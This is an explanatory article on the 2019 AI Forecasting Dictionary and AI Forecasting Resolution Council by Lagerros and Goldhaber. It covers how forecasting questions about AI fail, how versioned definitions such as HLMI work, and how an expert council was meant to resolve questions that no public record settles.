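# The AI Forecasting Dictionary and the AI Forecasting Resolution Council

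## Why forecasting questions about AI are hard to settle

The AI Forecasting Dictionary and the AI Forecasting Resolution Council are tools for people who write and answer forecasting questions about artificial intelligence. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who worked together as a small company called Parallel, published both in August 2019. The Dictionary defines terms that question writers use, so that their meanings stay fixed. The Council was to be a panel of AI researchers who would rule on questions that no public record could settle. A database of 76 questions about AI progress followed in September. These projects responded to a practical difficulty, which is that wording a statement about the future of AI well is much harder than putting a probability on it. The wording has to let everyone agree, when the date comes, whether the statement came true, and the answer has to tell them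 something they wanted to know.

### Questions, resolution and scores

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with probabilities, which are scored once the outcome is known. To make a question such as "Will it snow in Berlin on Christmas Day?" scorable, its writer has to add resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine whether the answer is yes or no. These would specify which weather station counts, how much snow is enough, and the hour by which it must fall. After the day has passed, the people running the forecasting project check the criteria against the record and issue a ruling, called the resolution, which determines the scores. If the criteria turn out to be ambiguous or inapplicable, they may annul the question, which means cancelling it without scoring anyone.

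The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe.

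Scoring forecasts rewards accuracy only if the forecaster and the judge have the same event in mind. A forecaster who reads the question differently from the judge can lose 0.64 points despite being right about what happened. Worse, anyone who notices the ambiguity in advance will start predicting how the judge will read the question. For this reason, Metaculus, a public forecasting platform that accepts questions from its users, has long guidelines for question writers, including a section on precise resolution criteria.

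### Importance against precision

Lagerros and Goldhaber used *operationalisation* to mean turning a vague uncertainty into a question with usable criteria, and they considered it an unsolved problem. Three of their examples show why.

"Will there be a slow take-off?" is an important question about whether advanced AI will transform the world gradually, with years to react, or suddenly. But no judge could resolve it, because neither "slow" nor "take-off" has an agreed threshold.

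Their second example, which raises the same worry, is whether world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year a doubling takes about 23 years. Someone with the world's economic accounts could settle this question, and it still bears on what people wanted to know. But forecasters improve by getting feedback, which might not come for a very long time here, so Lagerros and Goldhaber doubted that standard forecasting practice would help much.

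The last question is whether, by the end of 2020, there will be an agent that plays the video game StarCraft II at least as well as AlphaStar using less than $10,000 of publicly available computing power. AlphaStar was a DeepMind program that had recently beaten professional players. The question suits ordinary forecasting methods because its deadline is about a year away and its target is fairly definite. But its writers say it is only tangentially related to the take-off question that started the exercise.

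One partial remedy is to ask several questions that each cover part of the original uncertainty. In 2019 and 2020, Metaculus ran a separate site for AI questions, Metaculus AI, which offered this option under the name "Bayesian question cluster". Users could submit rough suggestions, because Metaculus wanted above all to hear why they cared about a question, and its AI team would help to operationalise it, find background data and set resolution conditions. This moves work from the user to the team, and a cluster takes more work than a single question.

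### Six ways for a question to fail

Lagerros and Goldhaber had written many AI questions by the time they published, and admitted that many of these, like most earlier public attempts, had gone wrong. They sorted the faults into six kinds and gave examples, but no count of how often each fault occurs.

One familiar problem is *ambiguity*, where a term has several meanings. Two examples are "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "hardcoded knowledge". *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by Rethink Priorities, describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris in which ambiguity caused trouble. The bet was on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell, for under $100, an item made primarily of a cultured animal product. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" meant, and the dispute went to an arbiter, who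 had to define the terms further.

*Underspecification* can occur even when every word is clear, because the criteria may not cover a situation that later arises. Suppose a question resolves positively if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer transcription errors than people do. An article then reports that the software makes fewer errors in some settings, such as meetings about personnel matters, but more in most others. The criteria don't specify whether the question should resolve positively in this case.

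A *spurious resolution* occurs when an outcome satisfies a question's wording but not its intent. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" appears to be about governments taking control of AI, but it would resolve as yes if the US government nationalized General Motors in a financial crisis and the company had a research division for self-driving cars. Something similar happened in 2009, when the US Treasury took a majority stake in General Motors. Parallel's *Best practices for question writing*, on the Dictionary's website, uses Ford in this example instead. A second example adapts a question from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The question was about loss of life in the South China Sea, where several states have rival claims, and a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat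 would have been enough for a yes.

The fault that matters most for the later design of the Council is the *trivial pathway*, in which an unrelated cause decides most of the outcome. Lagerros and Goldhaber asked when there would be a superhuman agent for the game Angry Birds that used no hardcoded knowledge. They were interested in what makes the game hard for a machine, such as simulating physics and planning ahead. But they found that the yearly contest for such agents drew little active interest and that performance had even declined over the years. The probability therefore depended mainly on whether anybody with enough money and competence would try. A forecaster could do very well on this question without knowing anything about progress in planning. A question on how efficiently the best agent for the game Dota 2 would learn in 2020 had much the same problem, because the sensible way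 to forecast it was to guess whether OpenAI would build a new agent.

Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance whose work they drew on, had expressed the requirement in terms of probabilities. Let E be the important event and Y the target named in the question. A good indicator has both P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) close to 1. The Angry Birds question fails the first condition because machines may well have the ability even if nobody builds the agent. The General Motors case fails the second because the target can happen without the event.

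*Failed parameter tuning* means choosing a question's numbers badly. The date when 100% of jobs will be automatable may depend on one odd occupation, such as underwater basket weaving (the paper's example), that resists automation for uninteresting reasons. The date for 99.999% could be very different. The opposite mistake is to set a threshold so extreme that nobody doubts the answer. For example, global investment in AI research and development was certain to stay below $100 trillion in 2021, because that is roughly the size of the whole world economy. A threshold between $30 billion and $1 trillion would have left the answer uncertain. If every competent forecaster gives 1%, the scores can't separate good forecasters from bad ones, and nobody learns much from the result.

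Finally, some questions reward dishonest forecasts. Lagerros and Goldhaber called these questions *non-incentive compatible*. One example is "Will the world end in 2024?" The argument above, by which a forecaster who believes the probability is 5% should say 5%, averages over both outcomes, but this forecast can be scored only if the world doesn't end. The loss is then p², so the best forecast is the lowest number the platform allows, typically 1%, whatever the forecaster believes.

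Fixing one of these faults can introduce another. A writer who tightens the criteria to remove ambiguity will often end up naming one benchmark, one game or one kind of publication, and every such choice allows for a spurious resolution or a trivial pathway. The StarCraft question, for example, is so precise that its resolution could depend on whether anyone tries to build a cheap AlphaStar.

### The argument from scale

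Avoiding all six takes time. Lagerros and Goldhaber estimated that writing and testing a single question could take many hours, and each forecasting project was starting from scratch, with little record of what others had learned. Their solution was to work out each definition once and reuse it. If a definition takes F hours to work out, and each question that uses it takes a further c hours, then n questions take an average of c + F/n hours each. A very detailed definition is therefore worth the time if a hundred questions will use it, but not if only one will.

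"The AI Forecasting Dictionary and the AI Forecasting Resolution Council" gives two ways to see that the number of questions is large. The first is to break a big question down. Progress in AI depends on hardware, software and data. Hardware in turn depends on economics and on how far algorithms can run in parallel. The economics has a supply side and a demand side, and each of those interacts with regulation and innovation. This one path through one branch already involves thousands of actors and hundreds of metrics.

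AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, had about 140 articles in its archive. If that is a tenth of what the group needs for its mission, it needs 1,400 articles. If each contains between 1 and 30 uncertain claims worth forecasting, there would be 1,400 to 42,000 claims to forecast. The Good Judgment Project, by comparison, answered roughly 500 questions in four years. At that pace, forecasting all the claims would take about 11 years for the low estimate and over 330 years for the high one.

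Lagerros and Goldhaber called this a guesstimate, and its range spans a factor of 30. The "tenth" is a supposition without evidence; if they had supposed a half, the range would start at 280. They noted that each uncertainty could become a question in many different ways, which would raise the number, and that one could prune the list to the important ones, which would lower it, perhaps by a lot. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, treats that project as an important source of evidence on how to forecast accurately, but its 500 questions are a shaky yardstick because they reflect what the tournament's sponsor chose to ask, not the most that forecasters could handle. Metaculus had passed 1,000 questions by early 2019, in under four years of operation.

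A weaker claim still holds. A serious effort to forecast AI would need many questions, so the amount of work each one takes matters. This claim had some independent support. The organisers of SciCast, a prediction tournament on science and technology that ran from 2013 to 2015, had also stressed the need to produce questions at scale, using templates and a style guide. More recently, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) present a system that uses language models to generate and resolve questions in large numbers. They describe the manual work as laborious, much as Lagerros and Goldhaber had, and say that earlier attempts to automate it were limited by their reliance on recurring data such as weather and stock prices.

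### People, money and dates

The project began some months before the tools appeared. On 30 January 2019, Lagerros announced in *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform* that he and Goldhaber had funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on risks to humanity's survival. They were inviting test users to a forecasting platform meant to help organisations in AI safety and policy. Lagerros wrote that its users already included superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) and researchers from OpenAI and UC Berkeley, and that it paid top commenters prizes of $400 and $200 every two weeks.

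The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) also supported the project that spring. Its *April 2019* grant list includes $27,000 for "Jacob L.", who had left a master's programme to work on the project full-time, to give researchers on existential risk "superforecasting ability with minimal overhead". Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, mentioned that the Metaculus team was helping the pair set up a private version of its platform for AI questions. In discussing a different forecasting grant in the same round, Habryka warned that getting people to use such platforms had proved very hard, and named two well-made tools that few had taken up. The warning applies fairly strongly to a shared dictionary, because the saving in the formula above depends entirely on n.

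Parallel credited Lagerros and Goldhaber with creating the Dictionary, in collaboration with Metaculus AI users and with funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It added that David Manheim was developing the Dictionary further.

The tools came out in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2019. The Dictionary appeared on 8 August, the Resolution Council on 29 August, and the question database, together with the six failure modes, on 3 September. The overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform (Lagerros's name on that site) and Goldhaber, covers only these three parts.

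A fourth post, on how to run a structured forecasting session, appeared on LessWrong on 6 September. Over about eight months of mostly weekly meetings, the organisers had settled on a format in which 4 to 12 forecasters clarify a question, forecast alone, analyse the question together in a shared document and then forecast again. They found that this reliably improved people's understanding of the question, but they were not sure whether it also encouraged groupthink.

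## The Dictionary: fixed and versioned definitions of AI terms

A shared definition saves time only if a question writer can cite it in a few characters and a judge can find the same wording years later. Lagerros and Goldhaber tried to make both possible with a web page of definitions and some rules for citing them. The published release, Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0*, lists 24 terms in its contents, including "adversarial example", five measures of computing power, "intelligence explosion" and "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI).

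### How entries and tags work

Parallel's *Guidelines* set out a template in which an entry has a name, a definition, examples and non-examples. Contributors may leave out the examples, but Parallel discouraged this because it can make questions harder to resolve. The term "adversarial example", for instance, means an input with a change that people wouldn't notice but that causes a system to misclassify it. One example is a transparent sticker with a few pixels on it that makes a Tesla misread a road sign and crash. A political sticker that causes the same crash is a non-example even if someone put it there with bad intent, a point the definition alone might have left unclear.

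An entry may also link to related entries and to published questions that use it. Parallel asked contributors to link to the latest copy of any outside page in the Internet Archive, which stores old versions of web pages. The link then keeps working if the original disappears, and a judge can check what forecasters could read at the time.

To use the Dictionary, a writer adds the tag [ai-dict-vX.Y.Z] to the end of a question, where X.Y.Z is the release number. Any term in the question that has an entry then takes its meaning from that release. A writer who wants another meaning puts "^" after the word, as in Parallel's example "I expect unsupervised language models to be human-level^ by 2024". Only words that have an entry may be marked this way, so a "^" always means that a standard definition exists but doesn't apply.

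The numbering follows Preston-Werner's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a set of rules for software releases. In a number such as 2.4.1, the 2 goes up when a change is incompatible with the old version, the 4 when developers add something compatible, and the 1 when they fix bugs. Once developers have released a version, they must put any change into a new one.

Forecasting needs this last rule because a definition may change before a forecast is judged. Suppose someone forecasts in 2019 that a certain job will be automatable by 2030, using the tag for version 0.3.0, and the editors later decide that their definition of "automatable" was too generous. They can publish a better one as version 0.4.0, perhaps after a verdict from the Resolution Council. The judge can still score the old forecast on the old wording, which Parallel kept on the code-hosting site GitHub.

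The analogy with software is imperfect because a developer can run old programs to see whether a change breaks them, while an editor who clarifies an edge case usually can't tell which open questions will depend on the change. An apparent bug fix may therefore reverse a resolution. A full version number avoids this problem because it refers to only one text, but some of Parallel's examples shorten the tag to "v2" or "v1.3", each of which could cover several releases.

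### A convention for forecasters

Parallel said it was not trying to establish a consensus among AI researchers. For scoring, a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" doesn't have to be the true one, as long as everybody uses it and it captures, in Parallel's words, "at least some natural category of things". Also, the intended users were forecasters, who overlap only partly with AI researchers.

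This method seems right to me, because waiting for researchers to agree on what intelligence is would have delayed the questions indefinitely.

A convention has no authority until people use it, so Parallel asked users to cite the Dictionary and released it under the MIT licence, which lets any project reuse the text. Parallel also wanted to flag words that different groups use differently, so question writers could pick one meaning or avoid the word.

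### One question worked through

Parallel's *Open Problems* includes the sample question "By 2029, will we have HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000)?" The bracket notation was only a proposal, but the entries in version 0.3.0 of the Dictionary contain the same three numbers.

Under the HLMI entry, a single system qualifies if people can use it to automate at least 95% of jobs, where jobs are the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A job is automatable if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with at most 6 months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. The general form of the definition is HLMI(p, m, k), where p is the minimum share of jobs, m is the maximum months of training, and k is the maximum cost as a multiple of the employee's.

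Luke Muehlhauser proposed the numbers in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. His version required a machine only to match the median worker, but the Dictionary requires it to do better.

At 10,000 times a salary of $50,000, a machine could cost $500 million a year and still count as HLMI. That salary is close to the actual US median, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts at $24.51 an hour for May 2025, or about $51,000 for a full-time year. Hardly any employer would pay 10,000 times as much for the same work, so the question is about what is technically possible. HLMI could arrive long before replacing workers with it saves money. If its cost started at the limit and halved every year, it would take more than 13 years to fall to the human wage.

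With about 830 occupations on the list, the 95% threshold requires a system to manage 789 and allows it to fail at 41, so a single odd occupation can't decide the answer. A system meets the threshold only once it can manage the hardest of the 789, and Muehlhauser expected a machine to be vastly superhuman at many other occupations by then.

But the 5% is a share of occupations, not workers, so the country's 2,030 mathematicians count for as much as its 4.3 million home health and personal care aides. Those aides, retail salespersons (3.9 million) and fast food and counter workers (3.9 million) are the three largest occupations, and together they make up nearly 8% of the employment that the Bureau counts. A system could fail at all three and still be allowed 38 more failures.

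The six-month limit is less clear. In Muehlhauser's list, it plainly applies to the machine. The Dictionary's shorter sentence could also mean that the machine competes with an employee who has had only six months of training. There is also no rule for whether general training counts toward the limit, so it is unclear whether a system would pass if a company spent a year training a general model and then adapted it to each job in a day.

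### Which list of jobs?

The Dictionary gives data scientist, statistician and machine learning developer as non-examples of a job because they supposedly were not on the official list. This has changed for data scientists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* includes them only in a combined category. The Bureau first published separate figures for them in the May 2021 data, when there were 105,980, according to its *Employment and wages for newly defined occupations, May 2021* (2022). By May 2025 there were 262,440. Statisticians should never have been a non-example, since they already had their own code in the May 2018 list, in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*.

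The entry's explanatory note adds to the confusion by discussing changes to "Research and Development in Biotechnology", which is an industry. The Bureau classifies occupations and industries separately, with about 830 occupations and 410 industries. A careful judge would choose the right list because the definition says "occupations", but the note points towards the list of industries.

The list will probably change again before the sample question closes. Under the schedule in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, agencies are due to adopt a new classification from 2028. Parallel advised writers to specify which version of the list they meant, but its sample question doesn't. The Dictionary's version number doesn't settle this, because it fixes the definition of "job" but not the Bureau's list. The choice of version could decide a close case. The previous revision led to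 new figures for more than 50 occupations, including several medical specialties such as paediatric surgery. A machine that can't perform surgery would fail at each new surgical specialty, and only 41 failures are allowed.

A Metaculus page for forecasts about jobs avoids some of this by giving each occupation's official code, with a description, examples and exclusions. But one of the occupations, "Financial Specialists, All Other", includes both bail bondsmen and executors of estates, so it is still hard to see who its median-skilled worker would be.

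Even so, the systems of 2026 clearly don't qualify, because far more than 41 of the listed occupations depend on physical work that no single system can do. The question would be harder for a system nearer the threshold. A judge would have to decide whether it could do hundreds of jobs at a price nobody has paid, and no public record would contain the answer.

### Other entries and the systems of 2026

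"Self-driving car" is one of the entries that still work well. Unless qualified, the term means a car at Level 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Such a car must be able to drive in all conditions that a human driver could manage, so a driverless taxi service confined to a few cities doesn't count.

Judges can use the "Compute, training" entry to resolve a question if the developer has published enough about the system. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The entry adopts a 2018 method by Amodei and Hernandez, which assumes that graphics chips run at about 33% of their peak speed. If a company used 10,000 chips with a peak of one petaflop/s each for 100 days, the total would be 10,000 × 1 × 100 × 0.33, or 330,000 petaflop/s-days. The 33% figure may be wrong for a given system, but because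 it is fixed, two judges with the same data will get the same answer.

The measure excludes hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings), the search for an architecture, and the other experiments in a paper. When a model learns from text written by another model, there is no rule for whether to count the computing power used to produce that text. The entry on "years of experience" does have a rule for a similar case, which excludes the experience behind any data that a system imitates.

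The definition of "credible technical announcement" would also be easy to apply to most public model releases. A blog post by one of the researchers, or a preprint, qualifies if it comes with sample outputs, a demonstration or credible media reports of the system in operation. A peer-reviewed paper in a well-known journal qualifies without them. An unsigned company post is harder to judge because the entry requires a researcher as co-author. A second-hand report is also harder, because a judge would have to decide whether it is at least as informative as "the median acceptable blog post", which the judge would also have to identify.

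"Human-machine intelligence parity" is much less useful, although its test is the most detailed in the Dictionary. The test comes from a 2016 Metaculus question by Anthony Aguirre. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking a machine and three graduate students the same questions. The students are from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favour the humans, and an independent person marks the answers blind. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the students.

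High scores on other exams can't settle this question. Somebody has to organise this particular exam, so the outcome may well depend on whether anyone does, which is a trivial pathway. The rules are also out of date. Everyone may use the internet but may not consult other people, and the test assumes that the candidate machine is not available online. The three students could still ask a different AI system, which in 2026 could answer many of the questions for them, so the test would compare the machine with people using AI.

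Parallel marked "deep learning" as disputed. Neural networks with hundreds of layers are definite examples, those with five or ten are unclear, and single-layer networks are non-examples. The entry does not cover a network with fifty layers. But most people would agree that the large language models of 2026 use deep learning, so the entry is good enough for questions about them. It would not settle whether some later method counts, because Parallel listed future advances that are "in some ways similar" to current neural networks as unclear.

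### An unstable release and a missing term

Parallel warned that version 0.3.0 was not yet stable, and under semantic versioning anything may change before version 1.0.0. The bare tag [ai-dict] means the latest stable release, so if 0.3.0 is the newest release and isn't stable, the tag refers to nothing. If version 1.0.0 appeared later, a question with the bare tag would get its definitions after people had forecast on it. Parallel did warn users that terms could change under the bare tag.

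The problem is easy to avoid, since the full tag for version 0.3.0 refers to a text that nobody may alter, stable or not.

A more serious gap is that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no entry. The entry for "comprehensive AI service", Eric Drexler's idea of many narrow systems that together do what none could do alone, lists AGI "as defined above" as a non-example, but no definition appears above it. The dictionary defines "AI safety research" as research intended to make future AGI safe, or to find alternatives to it. A question about the number of safety papers published in 2026 would therefore depend on an undefined term, and a judge would have to decide whether work on current chatbots counted.

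### The open problems

Parallel listed four ways to deal with big, vague words such as "AGI". Editors could number the rival definitions (AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on), choose one definition, replace the word with several narrower ones, or arrange definitions in a tree, where specific meanings inherit features from general ones. Version 0.3.0 partly takes the third approach, with entries for HLMI and parity, but still relies on the word "AGI".

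Writers still set their own thresholds. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* measures one period from the arrival of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That phrase is clear enough for an essay, but a scored question would also need a list of the jobs, a performance standard and a cost limit.

Parallel also had to decide how to handle definitions that contain adjustable numbers. It considered fixing the numbers for all future uses or allowing functions such as HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), which let writers choose numbers that suit their purpose. Muehlhauser suggested that someone interested in the job market might ask about 70% of occupations, 12 months of training and human cost, which would be HLMI(0.7, 12, 1). Functions also help check whether forecasts are consistent. Any system that satisfies HLMI(0.95, 6, 1) also satisfies HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000), so a forecaster should not give the first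 a higher probability than the second.

However, the proposed function's three numbers are not always enough. For someone worried about losing control of AI, Muehlhauser suggested considering only selected occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and comparing AI with workers at the 90th percentile of skill. The three numbers can't specify either choice. Adding more numbers would make room for both, but each new combination is a new question, and forecasts on different combinations are harder to compare.

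The last problem was that the Dictionary was a single text file in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Parallel considered Markdown very limited as a database but listed no alternatives. The search function depended on the size of the headings, and Parallel warned in a note on the site's code that a change in typography would break it. A database could have recorded that the definition of HLMI depends on "automatable", which in turn depends on "job", and so shown which questions needed attention whenever the Bureau revised its list.

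## The Resolution Council: expert verdicts where no public record decides

Better definitions can't settle every question, because sometimes everyone agrees on what the words mean but nobody has run the test that would supply the answer. Lagerros and Goldhaber intended the AI Forecasting Resolution Council for such cases. AI researchers would vote on how a question had turned out, and any forecasting project could use the verdicts. The founders launched the council early, as a beta version, to find out quickly how useful it was. The idea has come up again since. For instance, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" for questions that have no other source of resolution.

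### Four kinds of question

A *counterfactual question* is about what people could have done with the technology of a given date, whether or not they did it. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicted that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. Lagerros and Goldhaber thought it very plausible that the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go this way, could do it. But they wrote that nobody had bothered to build such an Othello program, so a strict judge would have to mark the prediction wrong.

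This is a trivial pathway, and it can reward the wrong forecaster. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is only a 10% chance that anyone will try. One gives the technology a 90% chance of being good enough and the other gives it 50%, so they should forecast 9% and 5%. If the technology arrives and nobody tries, the forecaster who doubted the technology more gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.0081.

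Lagerros and Goldhaber proposed asking forecasters instead whether experts would be more than 95% confident that someone could build the Othello agent with 2020 technology and a stated budget. The answer then depends much less on whether anybody tries to build it. The 95% threshold is strict, though. If well-calibrated judges are 80% confident that each of ten abilities is achievable, about eight of them are, yet all ten questions resolve as no. Forecasters therefore have to predict how much evidence there will be, as well as what is possible.

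*Similarity questions* compare results on different benchmarks. If a team trained an agent on a new version of Dota 2, for example, forecasters would want to know how it compares with OpenAI Five, which was trained on an older version. Without that comparison, forecasters have to guess which benchmarks researchers will still be using. Lagerros and Goldhaber thought future benchmark use was also worth forecasting, but in a separate question.

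*Definition-of-terms questions* overlap with the Dictionary. One example is what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge" in a game-playing system. Another is how much reward shaping, where designers give a system extra points for useful intermediate steps, a system can have before it is no longer learning from first principles. It is hard to draw that line in advance, but a panel can look at the actual system and decide.

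*Valuation questions* are about a chosen evaluator's opinion. Lagerros and Goldhaber's example was iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's plan for training AI systems in stages, with people and AI assistants together supervising each new system. Listing every experimental result that would make the plan look plausible would take a long time, so it is easier to ask how plausible the evaluator will find it in three years. The evaluator's sincere opinion is itself the outcome of the question, whereas judges could be mistaken about whether an Othello agent was achievable.

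### From request to verdict

A project that wanted a verdict had to submit an online form, the *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, with the exact wording that the council members would see and the date by which it needed an answer. Parallel promised to say within a week whether and when the council could take the request. Forecasters were supposed to see the same wording, which Parallel called the "Single Source of Truth", so that they and the council members would have the same event in mind.

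Parallel might then do some research and prepare a briefing for the members. It would also choose which requests to accept if there were too many. Projects could publish their requests in a database on the council's website or keep them private for internal use. Private verdicts would save less work overall because other question writers couldn't learn from them.

Parallel's sign-up form for members contained most of the other rules. The council would start with at least five members and possibly grow to 20 or more, from a range of organisations and technical fields. Parallel wanted "senior AI researchers" but set the minimum at roughly the level of a PhD student. Members also had to understand that a question's literal wording can differ from its intent. Each would sign a public pledge to answer on a date fixed in advance, then attend a meeting and vote. The council would meet once for each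 batch of questions, about once a quarter. Its membership would be public, but its discussions might follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants can repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

The sign-up form offered members a symbolic honorarium of an undecided amount, but the public announcement described them as volunteers. In the announcement, Lagerros and Goldhaber also set no limit on the number of judges, because they could randomly choose who voted on each question. They listed the first members and expected to add several more within months.

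Random selection makes a large council practical, but the verdict then depends partly on which members are drawn. If 12 of 20 members would vote yes on a question, a random panel of five has a yes majority about 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, the panel decides against the full council's majority.

Parallel estimated that each batch would take a member one hour to evaluate the questions at the start, two hours to settle all the resolutions, and 2 to 6 hours of overhead. That adds up to 5 to 9 hours per member, or 25 to 45 hours for five members, and four batches a year would take 100 to 180 hours. With ten questions in a batch, each verdict would take 2.5 to 4.5 hours of researchers' time in total, but each member would have 12 minutes to settle it. That might be enough for a clear case with a good briefing, but it seems short for deciding whether a lab could have built something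 that nobody has built.

The council would decide binary questions by majority vote, which Parallel considered the only fair method. This works less well when members must be 95% confident to vote yes. Suppose three members are 96% confident that an agent is achievable and the other two are 40% and 30% confident. The verdict is yes, three votes to two, although their average confidence is about 72%. If all five are 94% confident, the verdict is a unanimous no. Members could have avoided this by reporting their probabilities and applying the threshold to the average or the median, but they would also have needed a rule for choosing between the two.

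Members did not have to justify their votes. This saves time and protects them from arguments with disappointed forecasters. But Parallel planned to add the verdicts to the Dictionary to inform later cases, and verdicts without reasons are less useful as precedents. If the council ruled, without giving a reason, that a certain Dota agent had hard-coded knowledge, the next question writer wouldn't know which feature of the agent led to the ruling.

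### The database of 76 questions

The question database, which Lagerros and Goldhaber released under the same licence as the Dictionary, was a source of possible work for the council. Most of the material grew out of their work on Metaculus AI, where forecasters had often helped improve the resolution conditions, and several questions had forecasts and discussion there. Other questions came from a set published by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative or from the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, and Lagerros and Goldhaber often spent a lot of time repairing the conditions of these. They also included spreadsheets of data and of outside views, which are estimates based on how similar cases have turned out.

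A column called "Robustness" gave the authors' own overall estimate of how well each question avoided the six failure modes. Some of the questions they rated were their own. Anyone who wanted to change an entry had to write to Parallel and become an editor, because the software did not allow comments.

### The mathematics exam

Lagerros and Goldhaber gave a "high" robustness rating to the question of whether a neural model would reach at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. They thought that it looked vulnerable to several of the failure modes, but that its detailed conditions dealt with them. In the condensed form that they published, any one of three things would be enough for a yes:

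- a credible report of a neural model scoring at least 70% on the "task suite" from a 2019 DeepMind paper;
- a judgement by a council of experts that such a model was 95% likely to be achievable if a sufficiently competent lab tried;
- a judgement by a council, with 95% confidence, that a neural model's performance on another benchmark was equally impressive.

The DeepMind paper was evidently *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, in which Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) used a program to generate millions of questions in algebra, arithmetic, probability and other areas. They trained models on these questions and tested them in two ways. The interpolation tests had new questions of the same types, and the extrapolation tests had questions that were harder in some way, such as having larger numbers or more steps. An answer counted only if every character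 was right. They also gave their best model 40 questions from real British exams for 16-year-olds, leaving out any that needed a diagram or table. It got 14 right, equivalent to an E grade.

The condition about a reported score therefore has at least three readings. In October 2019, about a month after the database appeared, *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues) reported better results on the generated tests, but these results did not change the answer under any of the readings.

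| Test | Saxton and colleagues, April 2019 | Schlag and colleagues, October 2019 | At least 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 76% | 82% | Yes |
| Extrapolation | 50% | 55% | No |
| 40 real exam questions | 35% | – | No |

Saxton and colleagues used "task suite" for the generated questions, so a judge who read the question literally and looked at the interpolation tests could have resolved it as yes on the day it was published. A judge who averaged the two generated tests would have got 63% and left it open. The question's title points instead to the real exam, where a model would have needed 28 correct answers, twice as many as the best model had managed. Two people who had studied these faults closely had therefore given a high rating to a question with a serious ambiguity, though one example can't show how reliable the other ratings were.

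The council judges what a sufficiently competent lab could achieve, which removes the trivial pathway because the answer could be yes even if no lab tried. It also judges whether other results are equally impressive, which protects the question if researchers move to another benchmark. Both judgements help the question meet Dafoe's condition that the target should be reached if the important event happens. But each can also produce a mistaken yes. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one mistaken yes is nearly 10%. The question also needs to state the budget of a "sufficiently competent lab", which the Othello question had at least promised to do.

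The council could change a resolution from no to yes, but it could not overrule a reported score. This matters because, as Lagerros and Goldhaber admitted, the best result on a benchmark may exaggerate progress, since choosing the highest scorer partly selects for models that fit the benchmark's quirks. They had no good default way to handle this.

Saxton and colleagues found many such quirks. Their best model scored at least 90% on adding and subtracting several numbers, and on multiplying and dividing them, but only about 50% when a question mixed all four operations with parentheses. It added six ones correctly but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. One trained model answered 68 when asked to calculate 17 × 4, but 69 when the final full stop was missing. An expert panel that saw these errors might well have refused to call this exam-level mathematics, but under the published conditions a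 high enough score would have settled the question without the panel.

### Forecasting the judges

When a panel decides the outcome, forecasters can gain by studying the panel. A forecaster who knows that three of five judges are sceptical about self-play might improve their score without learning anything about AI. Lagerros and Goldhaber saw this problem and set two conditions for choosing evaluators of valuation questions. Forecasting the underlying event should generally be easier and take fewer resources than forecasting the evaluators' opinions. The evaluation should also track something important that is hard to define.

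The first condition plausibly holds for the Othello question, because competent judges will mostly follow the evidence, which forecasters can also study. It is harder to meet when the answer depends on the judges' taste, as when they must decide whether two benchmark results are equally impressive.

Some of the council's founders soon tested a related method. In December 2019 they and their colleagues published *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, which describes a small trial with a single judge. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each after roughly 45 minutes of research. She then spent six hours judging eight of the claims, chosen at random.

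A group of 19 forecasters with links to the organisers did well. Their combined forecast had an average log score of −0.5, about what someone gets for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Paid crowdworkers scored about −4, roughly what someone gets for giving such an event 5%. The organisers warned against reading much into the gap, because the crowdworkers had less time and did not know who the judge was. The organisers evidently expected that knowing the judge would help, and a panel on AI progress, such as the council, should keep that kind of advantage small.

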